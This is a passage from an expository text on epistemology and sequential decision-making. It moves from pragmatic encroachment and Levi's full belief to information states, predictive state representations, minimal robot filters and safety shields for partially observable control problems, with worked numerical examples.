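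The conclusion has odd consequences. Suppose a man needs to deposit a cheque but isn't sure enough that the bank will be open on Saturday to risk waiting until then. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne point out that waiting might become the better choice if he learned that his son's birthday party was on Friday. It would be bizarre if news of the party gave him knowledge of the bank's opening hours. Fantl and McGrath reply that their view doesn't imply that he knows, because he still couldn't properly rely on the bank being open, for instance by feeling relieved that he needn't check. But they concede that, on their view, he could regain the knowledge without new evidence about the bank if his deadline moved to the following Thursday.

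Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what a person should believe, can avoid this result. They answer that the allergy changes what the host should do but not what the host knows (1000-Word Philosophy, *Pragmatic Encroachment*, 2026). The debate remains open. Roeber (2016), in *The Pragmatic Encroachment Debate*, finds insurmountable problems both for arguments from general principles and for arguments from cases like these.

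Some philosophers extend the response from knowledge to belief. They hold that believing something means having enough credence in it to act as if it were true in the choices that matter, so Sarah may stop believing that the almond butter is on the right when the stakes rise. Ross and Schroeder object that beliefs would then change for irrelevant reasons. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny, so on this view merely being offered the bet would end her belief. Another problem concerns propositions that make no difference to any choice, such as one comparing the width of Salvador Dalí's moustache with the length of Cleopatra's nose. Any credence, however low, would be enough to act as if such a proposition were true, so on the simplest version of the view a person would believe both it and its negation.

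### Keeping the belief but returning to credences

In Ross and Schroeder's own account, Sarah keeps her belief but stops relying on it. Her disposition to treat the proposition as true is only a default, so when the consequences of a mistake become salient, she treats it as merely probable instead. Once Algernon has gone home, she can rely on the belief again without having to form it anew. This explains Stella's case better, since she can refuse the bet without changing her mind about steel.

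But Sarah still needs a way to know when to return to her credence. If she had to compare her credence with a threshold before relying on any belief, she would already be doing the work that the belief was supposed to save her. Staffel likewise points out that a person can't use an expected-utility calculation to decide which possibilities to ignore, because this would defeat the purpose of ignoring them.

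The threshold rule compares the probability of a mistake with how bad it would be relative to the benefit. Sarah can notice that a mistake would be fatal without asking how likely it is, so the procedure isn't circular if the severity alone prompts her to return to her credence. This will produce false alarms, since many ordinary activities carry some remote chance of death, but a false alarm requires only some extra thought.

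Missed alarms are more serious. If Sarah takes it as true that the almond butter is on the right, she doesn't consider the outcome in which Algernon eats peanut butter. Something else has to bring it to mind, such as the word "allergy" or the sight of the peanut butter jar. This can fail when two mistakes are dangerous only in combination. Suppose Sarah has a new guest, and her credence that the guest has no peanut allergy is 0.99. Her credence about the sandwich is still 0.999, and the two questions are independent.

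| | Guest has no allergy | Guest has a severe allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Almond butter on the right | Harmless (0.98901) | Harmless (0.00999) |
| Peanut butter on the right | Disappointing (0.00099) | Fatal (0.00001) |

If Sarah takes it for granted that the guest has no allergy, a mistake about the sandwich seems merely disappointing. If she takes the position of the sandwich for granted, a mistake about the allergy seems harmless. So considering the consequences of each mistake separately gives her no reason to return to her credences. Yet the chance of a fatal outcome is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit of about 1 in a million that follows from the earlier numbers.

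Sarah also needs a credence to return to, and an outright belief doesn't contain one. Staffel discusses Jonathan Weisberg's proposal that people construct their confidence when they recall something, partly from how easily it comes to mind. Ease of recall may be a poor guide to a chance as small as one in a million.

Switching between the two attitudes also takes effort. When the tennis fan rules out Los Angeles, her credences in the other two cities should each rise from 0.48 to 0.5 so that they sum to 1. This is the same calculation as updating on evidence, although the fan has learned nothing new, and Staffel calls it pseudo-conditionalization. In large problems it can be as demanding as the reasoning that outright belief was meant to simplify. Staffel suggests that people use rougher methods and tolerate some incoherence, which usually does little harm if they ignore only very improbable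 possibilities. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* proposes a version that requires less computation, in which people also have outright beliefs about which propositions affect the probability of which others.

People seem to pay more attention to small chances of error when the stakes are high. Staffel cites evidence of this from the literature on pragmatic encroachment, though she says more research is needed on how people do it. She gives travel insurance as an example of a case where they should. A serious accident on holiday may be very unlikely, but someone who assumed it wouldn't happen would see no reason to insure against a medical bill that could bankrupt them.

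### Isaac Levi and serious possibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter account, in which there is no lower credence to return to. He held that a person's state of opinion consists of the set of propositions she outright believes, which he calls her state of "full belief", and a rule that specifies what her credences should be, given any such set. Her outright beliefs determine which possibilities are serious, and her credences cover only those, so anything she outright believes has probability 1 for her. In *Belief, Doubt, and Evidentialism*, Levi (2012) gives the example of his own belief that William Henry Seward was Secretary of State under Abraham Lincoln and Andrew Johnson, on which he would bet his "bottom dollar".

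If Sarah believed in this sense that the almond butter was on the right, she would assign no probability to a fatal mistake and have no reason to choose the tuna. Ross and Schroeder argue that a disposition to treat something as true would lead to dangerously irrational choices if it could never be overridden. A defender of Levi can answer that Hannah's word justifies only a high credence, so Sarah shouldn't outright believe what she was told. This protects Algernon, but it leaves people with far fewer outright beliefs and therefore much less simplification.

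Levi thought that such beliefs could be revised. A person sees no serious possibility that her current beliefs are false, and in this sense treats them as infallible. But they aren't incorrigible, because she can still have good reason to revise them later. Hansson (2010) discusses Levi's distinction in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility*. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Levi (2016) says that the aim of inquiry is to gain valuable information while avoiding error.

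Critics doubt that these commitments fit together. Bayes' rule can't lower a probability of 1, whatever the evidence, so a person needs some other way to give up a belief. She also needs a reason to give it up, but she sees no serious possibility that the belief is wrong, so she would expect to lose information she values without correcting any error.

One of Levi's examples shows the practical danger. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American leaders presumably regarded it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. If they saw no serious possibility that he lacked them, they had no reason to let the weapons inspectors continue. A set of possibilities can support some guarantees of safety, but only if it includes the true one, and the leaders' certainty removed their reason to check whether theirs did.

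## What must a summary keep when decisions follow one another?

A person who relies on an outright belief can go wrong when the stakes change, but a summary can fail even when the stakes stay the same, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

### Running the machine twice

Running the machine carries the same near-term risk, 0.055, under beliefs A and B. Now suppose each run can also heat the machine. A cool machine becomes warm with probability 0.1, a warm machine becomes hot with probability 0.3, and a hot machine stays hot. The agent gets no readings between runs and doesn't find out whether a violation occurred, so it updates its belief from these probabilities alone.

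| | Cool | Warm | Hot | Risk of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief A now | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Belief A after one run | 0.630 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0.0995 |
| Belief B now | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Belief B after one run | 0.405 | 0.430 | 0.165 | 0.142 |

The risk rises faster under belief B because the machine is more likely to be warm, and a warm machine can still turn hot. A rule that receives only 0.055 has to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't update the risk correctly for both.

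With the earlier limit of 0.06, this wouldn't matter yet, because the agent should vent the machine next under either belief. With a limit of 0.13, it should run the machine again under belief A and vent it under belief B. An agent that had stored only 0.055 and considered the two beliefs equally likely would estimate the next risk at about 0.121 and run the machine in both cases.

The missing information can even change the first choice. Suppose the agent has two decisions left, venting returns the machine to cool, each run brings a benefit of 6, and a violation carries a penalty of 100. Under one belief, the machine is warm with probability 0.2 and otherwise cool. Under another, it is hot with probability 1/30 and otherwise cool. The near-term risk of running is 0.02 under both.

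| Plan | Expected value if possibly warm | Expected value if possibly hot |
|---|---|---|
| Run, then run | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Run, then vent | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Vent, then run | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With one decision left, the agent should run the machine under either belief, for an expected gain of 4. With two left, the agent should vent first if the machine may be warm, but run it twice if it may be hot. The first run may turn a warm machine hot and make the second run much riskier, while a hot machine can't get worse.

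### Two conditions for replacing the history

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, state the two conditions for an information state precisely. Let h be the history, z the summary computed from it, a an action, R the immediate reward and z′ the summary's next value. For every history and action:

1. E[R | h, a] = E[R | z, a]. The summary predicts the expected reward of each action as well as the history does.
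2. Pr(z′ | h, a) = Pr(z′ | z, a). The summary predicts its own next value as well as the history does.

The number 0.055 meets the first requirement, because running is worth 0.5 on average whichever belief produced that number, but it fails the second, because its next value could be 0.0995 or 0.142.

The proof that the two conditions are enough works backwards from the last decision. At that point only the immediate reward matters, so by the first condition the summary gives the value of every action. One decision earlier, an action's value is its expected reward plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. By the first condition, the summary gives the expected reward. The value of the next situation depends only on the next summary, and by the second condition the current summary gives the probability of each possible next summary. The same argument applies to every earlier decision,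 so an agent that plans with the summary gives each action the same value as one that plans with the whole history. Subramanian and colleagues extend the result to endless sequences of decisions, provided that rewards are bounded, later rewards count for less and the same predictions apply at every step.

Neither condition requires the summary to predict everything the agent will observe. For example, if a television beside the machine affects neither the machine nor the rewards, the summary can leave it out, no matter how hard its next picture is to predict.

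### The full belief, and some smaller information states

The full belief meets both conditions, because it determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of the next belief. In 1965, Åström used this property to turn a partially observable problem into a fully observable one whose state is the belief. In the same year, Charlotte Striebel defined sufficient statistics for optimal control.

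In 1973, Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik published an algorithm that avoids storing a separate value for every belief. The expected total reward of a fixed plan is a weighted sum of the state probabilities. For example, if w and h are the probabilities that the machine is warm and hot, running it twice is worth 11 − 34w − 119h. The value of the best plan at each belief is the highest of several such sums, so the values form a surface of flat pieces over the triangle of possible beliefs, and the algorithm can store those pieces. All this assumes that the agent's goal is a sum of rewards, which is not true of some safety goals.

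Some problems have smaller information states. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose wear can be seen only by inspecting it. An agent deciding when to inspect it needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. These two facts determine the belief, and the agent can keep track of them without knowing how fast the machine wears.

The heating machine works the same way if venting cools it and the agent gets no readings, because the number of runs since the last vent then determines the belief. The risk of the next run is 0 after a vent, 0.01 after one run, 0.034 after two and 0.066 after three. With a limit of 0.06, the agent should run the machine three times and then vent it, so it only needs to remember a count of up to three. In this version even the near-term risk is an information state, because each count has a different risk. Whether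 a risk figure is enough therefore depends on which histories could have produced it.

### Summaries that nearly meet the conditions

A summary learned from data will rarely meet the two conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues measure the shortfall with two errors. The reward error, ε, is a limit on how far the reward predicted from the summary can be from the expected reward given the history. The prediction error, δ, is a limit on the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the summary's next value. They prove that an agent that plans with the summary loses at most

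2(ε + γρδ) ÷ (1 − γ)

in expected total reward compared with an agent that makes the best use of the whole history. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now, and ρ converts an error in probabilities into an error in value.

Each step contributes an error of at most ε + γρδ, and summing the discounted errors divides this bound by 1 − γ. The factor of 2 arises because the value the agent computes may differ from both the best achievable value and the value its own choices achieve.

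Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that γ is 0.9, so the total can't exceed 10. The summary predicts rewards to within 0.01 and puts at most one percentage point of probability in the wrong place. Subramanian and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two distributions, which gives twice the usual "total variation" distance, so δ is 0.02. With this distance, ρ is half the range of the computed values, or at most 5. The loss is then at most

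2 × (0.01 + 0.9 × 5 × 0.02) ÷ 0.1 = 2

This is a fifth of the largest possible total. If γ is 0.99 instead, the total can reach 100 and ρ can reach 50, and the same errors give a bound of 200 on the agent's loss. This bound guarantees nothing, because it is twice the largest possible total.

The choice of distance also matters, because total variation treats all wrong values as equally wrong. If a summary predicts with certainty that the next risk will be 0.0995 and it turns out to be 0.142, the total variation distance is 2, the maximum. The Kantorovich distance, which measures how far probability has to move, is only 0.0425. With the Kantorovich distance, ρ is the steepest rate at which the computed value changes with the summary, so a small prediction error matters little if nearby summaries have similar values.

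Yang (2023), in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments*, says it is unclear whether these bounds are tight or lead to good performance in practice. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), however, report in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that training neural networks to reduce the two errors significantly improved performance on the larger, more complicated tasks in a set of simulated grid worlds. This training made no measurable difference to a method in which part of the training already used the hidden state.

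But a low training error doesn't establish the guarantee, because training reduces the average error on the available data, while the bound requires small errors for every history, including rare ones that may be the most dangerous. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) develops a counterpart for worst-case goals.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

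A predictive state representation replaces the probabilities of hidden states with probabilities of what the agent would observe if it took certain actions. Michael Littman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2002.

Suppose that the agent can observe violations. It could then store r₀, the probability of a violation on the next run, and r₁, the probability of one on the run after that. These are 0.055 and 0.0995 under belief A, and 0.055 and 0.142 under belief B. The probability for a third run in a row follows from the first two:

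r₂ = 0.018 + 1.6r₁ − 0.63r₀

This gives about 0.143 under belief A and 0.211 under belief B. Temperature doesn't appear in the formula, but r₀ and r₁ together determine the probabilities of cool, warm and hot. So if the agent sees whether a run causes a violation, it can update both numbers by Bayes' rule.

More generally, the probability of any sequence of observations under a fixed series of actions is a weighted sum of the state probabilities. With n hidden states, at most n such sums can be independent, so n well-chosen predictions determine all the others. Two are enough for the machine because the probabilities of its three states add up to 1.

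An agent can learn such predictions from its observations alone, without a model of the hidden states. But Subramanian and colleagues point out that a summary sufficient for predicting observations may not be enough to predict rewards. If the agent's sensors don't register violations, a summary could predict every reading perfectly and contain no information about the risk.

### When can an agent forget old observations?

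Many learning systems, including the risk model of Liu and colleagues, keep a window of the last few observations and actions. Sometimes a window loses nothing, as when an agent sees the true state after a fixed delay. The last state it saw and the actions it has taken since then form an information state. In the heating machine, an agent that vents after every three runs needs to remember only its last three actions.

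Sinha and Mahajan note, though, that a finite window is not, in general, an information state. How much information it loses depends on how long old differences between beliefs keep affecting predictions. Suppose one agent starts with belief A, another starts with belief B, and both keep running the machine without readings. The gap between their estimates of the next run's risk is zero at first, grows to 0.09 after five runs and then shrinks. It falls below 0.01 after 30 runs, by which time each agent is more than 95% sure the machine is hot. An agent could therefore discard an old observation too early if it checked only whether that observation affected the current risk.

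Control theorists use "filter stability" to mean the tendency of beliefs with different starting points to converge when updated on the same observations. Informative readings can speed this up. A perfect thermometer would make all earlier observations irrelevant at once, as would a vent that always cooled the machine. But if the agent observes a hidden, permanent fact only once, such as a defect found during installation, that observation can matter indefinitely, and any fixed-length window of recent observations will eventually drop it.

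When a summary isn't an information state, the best rule for choosing actions from it may have to change over time. Sinha and Mahajan give an example with a row of numbered cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action depends on the cell number, but the agent sees only the cell's colour, which is one of two. With a discount factor of 0.9, a schedule that sets the action for each time step earns the maximum of 10, while the best unchanging rule that maps each colour to an action earns about 4.0. The schedule works because the agent can work out which cell it has reached from the time step.

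In another of their examples, the agent observes nothing useful, and the best rule that stays the same over time chooses between two actions at random, taking one with probability 0.39. Randomness helps only because the rule can't change. Sinha and Mahajan prove that when rules can change over time, some deterministic rule does as well as any random one.

With an insufficient summary, the same current risk can also lead to a different average future risk when the agent changes its behaviour. If past behaviour makes beliefs A and B equally common, a current risk of 0.055 leads on average to a next risk of 0.121. If a new rule makes belief B nine times as common as belief A, the average rises to 0.138, above a limit of 0.13. Sinha and Mahajan describe the same problem in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. With a summary that isn't an information state,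 the estimates still converge under standard conditions, but to values that depend on how the agent behaved while learning. Estimates from a cautious trial period may therefore be wrong for a bolder rule.

### The smallest filter

Steven LaValle and other roboticists have studied how little a robot needs to remember to complete a task. They describe its memory as a filter, a set of internal states with a rule for moving from one to another after each observation. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues distinguish keeping track of the world from choosing actions, which may require less information.

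The second condition for an information state has a similar test that doesn't use probabilities. If a filter gives each history a label, the labels are sufficient when any two histories with the same label still share a label after the same new input. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a robot that has to judge from colour readings whether it is crossing a set of gates in a consistent direction. The sequences red–green and red–green–red require the same verdict, but after one more green reading they require different ones. The verdict alone is not a sufficient label, so the filter has to give some histories with the same verdict different labels.

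Choosing actions can require the same kind of split. In an example by Sakcak and colleagues, a robot has to reach the last of four cells along a path that goes right, up and right again. It doesn't know where it starts, and its sensor recognises only the goal. The robot tries to move right, then up, then right, and stops when it reaches the goal. If the filter stored only the next action, the first and second moves right would share a state. The smallest filter in their framework has six states, which correspond to the sets of cells where the robot might be, including an empty set for readings that should be impossible. In this case, choosing actions requires as much memory as tracking the possible positions.

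Other tasks allow an even smaller summary. Sakcak and colleagues consider a robot in a polygonal space with no internal obstacles. Its sensor detects only gaps, the directions in which the distance to the wall changes abruptly. The smallest filter that lets the robot take the shortest path to any corner is a tree of these gaps, which contains no coordinates.

Sakcak and colleagues prove that every rule for acting has a unique smallest filter in this framework. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak and LaValle, 2023) presents similar results for a broader range of tracking and planning tasks. However, a filter that is enough to carry out a rule may not be enough to work out a new one. In the machine example, the agent can tell from the counter when to vent, but if the risk limit changed, it would also need to know the risk for each count.

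Finding the smallest filter becomes much harder if the designer can ignore impossible readings. After the robot's second move right, it should always see the goal, so the filter's response to any other reading doesn't matter. The designer can merge the two "right" states and drop the state for impossible readings, which leaves four states instead of six.

In larger filters, such merges can conflict. State 2 may be compatible with both state 1 and state 3, even though states 1 and 3 are incompatible with each other. *Improper Filter Reduction* (2017) reports that Jason O'Kane and Dylan Shell proved that finding the smallest filter is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as filters grow. *Nondeterminism subject to output commitment in combinatorial filters* (2022) notes that the proof uses graph colouring, the problem of using as few colours as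 possible while giving connected points different colours.

Merging two states also means merging the states that follow them after the same observation. *A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently* (Zhang and Shell, 2022) shows that these forced merges are a separate source of difficulty. Some classes of filter can be minimized efficiently, including those that specify what to do after every observation in every state.

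A smaller filter may also be worse at detecting errors in the robot's model of the world. If the wheels slip on the second move right, the robot gets a reading that its model rules out. The six-state filter moves to the state reserved for such readings. The four-state filter moves to "up", as it would after the first move right, and keeps no record that anything went wrong.

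## Which summary does each meaning of "safe" require?

The smallest summary an agent needs depends on the rule it has to follow, which depends on what its designer means by "safe". A designer may want a temperature to stay near a target, to exceed a limit only rarely, or never to exceed it. Each goal requires different information from the history. Even the full belief may not be enough for one common goal, which is to get through a whole run without a violation.

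### Staying close to a target

Suppose an agent wants to keep a temperature close to a target. Its belief about the current deviation has mean m and variance v, and it can change the temperature by u. Random noise with mean zero and variance n then affects the result. If the cost is the square of the next deviation plus the square of the change, the expected cost is

(m + u)² + u² + v + n

The agent can't change v or n, so its best action is u = −m/2, which depends only on m. If the temperature is 4 degrees too high on average, the agent should lower it by 2 degrees, whether the standard deviation of its belief is 0.1 degrees or 5. Greater uncertainty raises the expected cost of every action by the same amount.

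This property is called certainty equivalence, because the agent can act as if the mean were certainly the true value. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved versions of it in the 1950s. It extends to sequences of decisions in linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In these systems, the variance of the belief depends on the accuracy of the sensors and the time elapsed, but not on the readings or the actions. A designer can therefore calculate the variance in advance, and the agent needs to store only the mean and the time.

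The argument fails if some actions make later readings more accurate, because the variance then depends on what the agent does. A quadratic cost also describes many safety goals poorly. It gives the same penalty to a temperature 10 degrees too low as to one 10 degrees too high, even if only heat is dangerous, and it has no limit beyond which harm begins.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

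Now suppose the temperature must not exceed 100, and the agent has a Gaussian belief about it with a mean of 90. The probability of a violation is about 0.0004 if the standard deviation is 3, but 0.16 if it is 10. An agent that kept only the mean could not tell these cases apart. To keep the probability below 0.01, the mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations below the limit, so it can be as high as 93 in the first case but only 76.7 in the second.

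The mean and standard deviation are enough here because they determine the whole Gaussian distribution. For other distributions, they only bound the probability of a violation. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity lies k or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1 ÷ (1 + k²). With a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3, the bound is about 0.083, roughly 190 times the Gaussian figure. An agent that needs a tighter guarantee has to know more about the upper tail of its belief, or store the probability of a violation itself.

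The agent may also be unsure of the probabilities in its model. Suppose it believes a machine is hot with probability 0.1 and otherwise cool. An alarm sounds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the machine is hot, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if it is cool. After an alarm, the probability that the machine is hot is between 0.28 and 0.5. If running a hot machine causes a violation with probability 0.6, the risk of running is between 0.168 and 0.30, so it may or may not exceed a limit of 0.2.

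*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a safety filter for this situation. It permits an action only if the action is safe enough under every belief that the history and the ranges allow, so it would block "run" here. The agent now needs a set of beliefs instead of one. Even if this set starts out convex, a single update can make it non-convex, and tracking it exactly is generally intractable. The filter therefore uses a simpler set that contains it, which preserves the guarantee but may block some actions that are safe enough.

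If the limit applies to a whole run, the agent also needs to know how much risk it may still take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the case where the agent can observe the state. It pairs each state with an allowance, which caps the probability of a violation from that point on. Suppose the allowance is 0.10 and an action leads to one of two states with even odds. The agent could set the next allowance to 0.10 in both states, or to 0.02 in one and 0.18 in the other, because both pairs average 0.10. Each allowance must be at least the lowest risk the agent can achieve from that state. The right action in a state can therefore depend on the agent's remaining allowance, so the state alone is not a sufficient summary.

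### Never causing a violation

If the agent must never cause a violation, all that matters about a probability is whether it is zero, so the belief support is enough. For the machine that heats up as it runs, the support is {cool} after a vent, {cool, warm} after one run and {cool, warm, hot} after two. Running is harmless only if the machine is cool, so the agent has to vent after every run, whereas a risk limit of 0.06 allowed three runs in a row. The agent would have to vent after every run even if a cool machine had only a one in a million chance of becoming warm.

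*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives a general result for "reach-avoid" goals, which require an agent to reach a target with probability 1 without entering an unsafe state. If an agent can guarantee such a goal from one belief, it can do so from any other belief with the same support. The avoidance part holds because beliefs with the same support give positive probability to the same states. Changing those probabilities changes how likely each course of events is, but not which courses are possible, so a plan that cannot lead to an unsafe state from one belief cannot lead to one from the other.

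The agent can update the support without knowing any probabilities. It lists every state that its action could lead to from any state in the current support, then removes those that could not have produced the latest observation. This is useful when a designer knows what can happen but not how often.

A safety filter, called a shield, can use the support to restrict the agent's choices. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) describes how to compute a "winning region", a set of supports from which the agent can guarantee that it reaches its goal. The shield then blocks any action that might take the agent out of the region. Because the region doesn't depend on the rewards or on the exact transition probabilities, the same shield can protect an agent that is still learning which actions earn rewards.

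Tracking one support takes little memory, since each state needs only one bit. Working out which supports belong to the winning region is much harder, because n states have 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. There are 1,023 for 10 states and more than a billion for 30. A world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so the number of possible supports has more than 300,000 digits. Many of these supports may never arise, but the number that do can still be very large.

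Looking for a large winning region instead of the largest reduces the work. The agent is still safe if it stays inside the region, though the shield may block some harmless actions. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) presents an algorithm that computes "factored" winning regions for large problems, and uses them to restrict a planner that chooses actions as it goes. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller "sub-shields", which limit how large the support can become.

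These guarantees depend on the model including every transition that can occur. If the machine can overheat in a way the model omits, the support may exclude the true state, and the shield may allow a dangerous action. Including transitions that never occur is a safer error, because it can only add states to the support. The compositional method's partial model errs in this direction.

The goal can also be too strict to achieve. A Gaussian belief gives some probability to every temperature, so no action can guarantee that the temperature stays below 100. Under this goal, a risk of 0.0004 is as unacceptable as one of 0.16. A designer then has to accept a small risk or assume a bound on the noise.

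### Limiting the worst case

In worst-case control, the designer knows which disturbances are possible but assigns them no probabilities. The agent chooses the strategy with the best worst-case outcome. This gives up some average performance for a guarantee that holds on every run, which suits systems such as water reservoirs, where a single failure can do great damage.

Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems*, show that the set of states consistent with the history is enough if only the cost at the end of the run counts. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* covers the case where the goal is to minimise the highest single-step cost, for which the same set is enough. Never causing a violation is a special case of this goal, in which a violation has a cost of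 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

The set is no longer enough when damage adds up. Suppose a plant has a fault in either its left or its right pipe, and the agent's last decision is which one to close. Leaving the faulty pipe open will cause a leak that does 5 units of damage. Earlier leaks, which the agent could not detect, may have done up to 8 units of damage if the fault is on the left and up to 2 if it is on the right.

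| Action | Highest total damage if the fault is on the left | Highest total damage if the fault is on the right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the left pipe | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Close the right pipe | 13 | 2 | 13 |

The agent should close the left pipe. If the figures for past damage were swapped, it should close the right one. The set of possible states is {left, right} in both cases, so an agent that kept only this set could not choose correctly every time.

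An agent that minimizes expected total damage can ignore past damage when choosing its next action. The expected total is the expected past damage plus the expected future damage, and the action can't change the past part. To minimize the highest possible total, though, the agent needs to know which past damage goes with which state. The highest total can be less than the highest past damage plus the highest future damage, because the two may belong to different states.

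*On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) proves that the highest accumulated cost for each possible state is a sufficient summary of the past. Only the differences between these costs matter, so the agent could replace 8 and 2 with 0 and −6. The set of all possible pairs of state and accumulated cost is also sufficient, but it is much larger. With three states and four possible accumulated costs, the paper's formulas allow for 4,096 such sets, compared with 64 values of the smaller summary.

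If the cost of each step before the last depends only on the action, the set of possible states is enough again, because the agent knows its total cost so far whatever the true state is. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (Dave, Faros and colleagues, 2023) describes a related simplification for problems in which the agent can observe each cost as it occurs.

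Dave and colleagues tested their approach on an agent that chases a target across a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles. The agent knows its own position but receives imprecise readings of the target's. It incurs a penalty of 0.5 for each diagonal move and a final penalty equal to its distance from the target. A sufficient summary is the agent's position and the set of cells where the target might be. The researchers also tried an approximate summary that rounds the target's possible positions to a coarser grid. For one of the six starting arrangements, this reduced the computing time from 330 to 36 seconds. But the approximate calculation gave a worst-case total penalty of 8.5, while the exact one showed that no strategy can guarantee less than 9.5. An agent relying on the approximate figure would therefore expect a better guarantee than is possible.

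### Keeping a whole run safe

A common safety goal is to maximise the probability that a run contains no violation. Suppose each step has the value 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise. The product of these values is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise, so the goal is to maximise the expected value of this product.

The full belief is sufficient for maximising an expected sum of rewards, but not always for an expected product, because a single past zero makes the product zero whatever values follow. The agent therefore also needs the probability that a violation has already happened, which can differ from state to state. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, credit Albert Shiryaev's 1964 work with the observation that the full belief is insufficient for such goals.

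Suppose the fault in the plant with two pipes is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4. The probability that no leak has occurred so far is 0.2 if the fault is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The agent has one decision left. Closing the faulty pipe prevents a leak, and leaving it open causes one.

| | No leak so far | Leak already | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
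| Fault on the left | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Fault on the right | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The last column gives the ordinary full belief. Under this belief, closing the left pipe is the better way to prevent a further leak, because it works with probability 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the right pipe. But the whole run is free of leaks only if no leak has occurred so far and the agent closes the correct pipe. The probability that both hold is 0.12 if the agent closes the left pipe and 0.40 if it closes the right one, so it should close the right pipe for whole-run safety.

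A second history leads to the same belief, 0.60 and 0.40, but rules out any earlier leak. After this history, the agent should close the left pipe, which gives a 0.60 probability of a leak-free run. If the two histories are equally common, an agent that keeps only the ordinary belief does best by always closing the right pipe, which keeps 40% of runs free of leaks. An agent that can distinguish the histories keeps 50% free of leaks.

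### Adding a "safe so far" flag

Ding, Abate and Tomlin (2013), in *Optimal Control of Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems for Safety Specifications*, restore the belief's sufficiency by changing the state. They add a flag that starts at 1 and becomes 0 after a violation:

next flag = current flag × (1 if the current state is safe, 0 otherwise)

Once the flag is 0, it stays 0. The agent receives a single reward of 1 at the end of the run if the flag is 1 and the final state is safe. The expected reward equals the probability that the whole run was safe, so the goal is again a sum of rewards, in which only the last can be nonzero. The usual result then applies, so the full belief over the state and flag together is sufficient.

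In the plant, this belief consists of the four entries 0.12, 0.48, 0.40 and 0. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule, like any other. When a violation is possible, the agent also moves the corresponding probability from the "no leak so far" column to the "leak already" column.

Lesser and Oishi reach the same result without changing the problem into one with a final reward. Their summary gives, for each state, the probability that the system is in that state and has been safe until now, up to a common scaling factor. For the plant, this is the "no leak so far" column, 0.12 and 0.40. The agent can update these numbers without the other column, because a run that has already failed can never become safe again. The summary is no larger than the ordinary belief but contains different information. The agent can't work out from 0.12 and 0.40 alone that the fault is probably on the left.

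Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of four squares, of which only the middle two are safe. At each step, the agent moves one square left or right, or stays in place if it would run off the end. A sensor reports which half of the row the agent is in and is correct with probability α. The agent starts on a safe square with probability β. The highest achievable probability of staying safe throughout is αβ, however long the run. The agent needs one correct reading to choose its first move. If it is still safe after that move, it must be on the square it was aiming for, and it can then alternate between the two safe squares.

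Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so that all four squares are equally likely at the start. The agent reads "left", moves right and reads "left" again. Its ordinary belief now gives probability 0.73 to square 2, 0.18 to square 3 and 0.09 to square 4. Moving right gives it the best chance of being safe after its next move. But it can be on square 2 only if it started on square 1, which was already a violation. If it has been safe so far, it is on square 3 and has to move left to stay safe. Over two moves, an agent that considered only its future safety would stay safe throughout with probability 0.32, compared with 0.40 for the best rule.

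The flag is unnecessary if the ordinary state already records past violations, as when a crashed drone stays on the ground. The agent also doesn't need a probability for the flag if it can observe every violation, because it then knows the flag's value. The ordinary belief is not enough when violations can go unnoticed and leave no lasting trace in the state.

For problems with finitely many states, adding the flag at most doubles the number of states, which adds little to the difficulty. Finding the best rule is already PSPACE-complete in general, so no efficient method is known that works for every case. With continuous states, the belief can also become harder to describe. Lesser and Oishi consider a heater that has to keep a room between 17.5 and 22 degrees. The initial belief is Gaussian, but removing the runs that have left this range cuts off the ends of the distribution, so it is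 no longer Gaussian and a mean and standard deviation no longer describe it exactly.

### Should an agent write off a run that has already failed?

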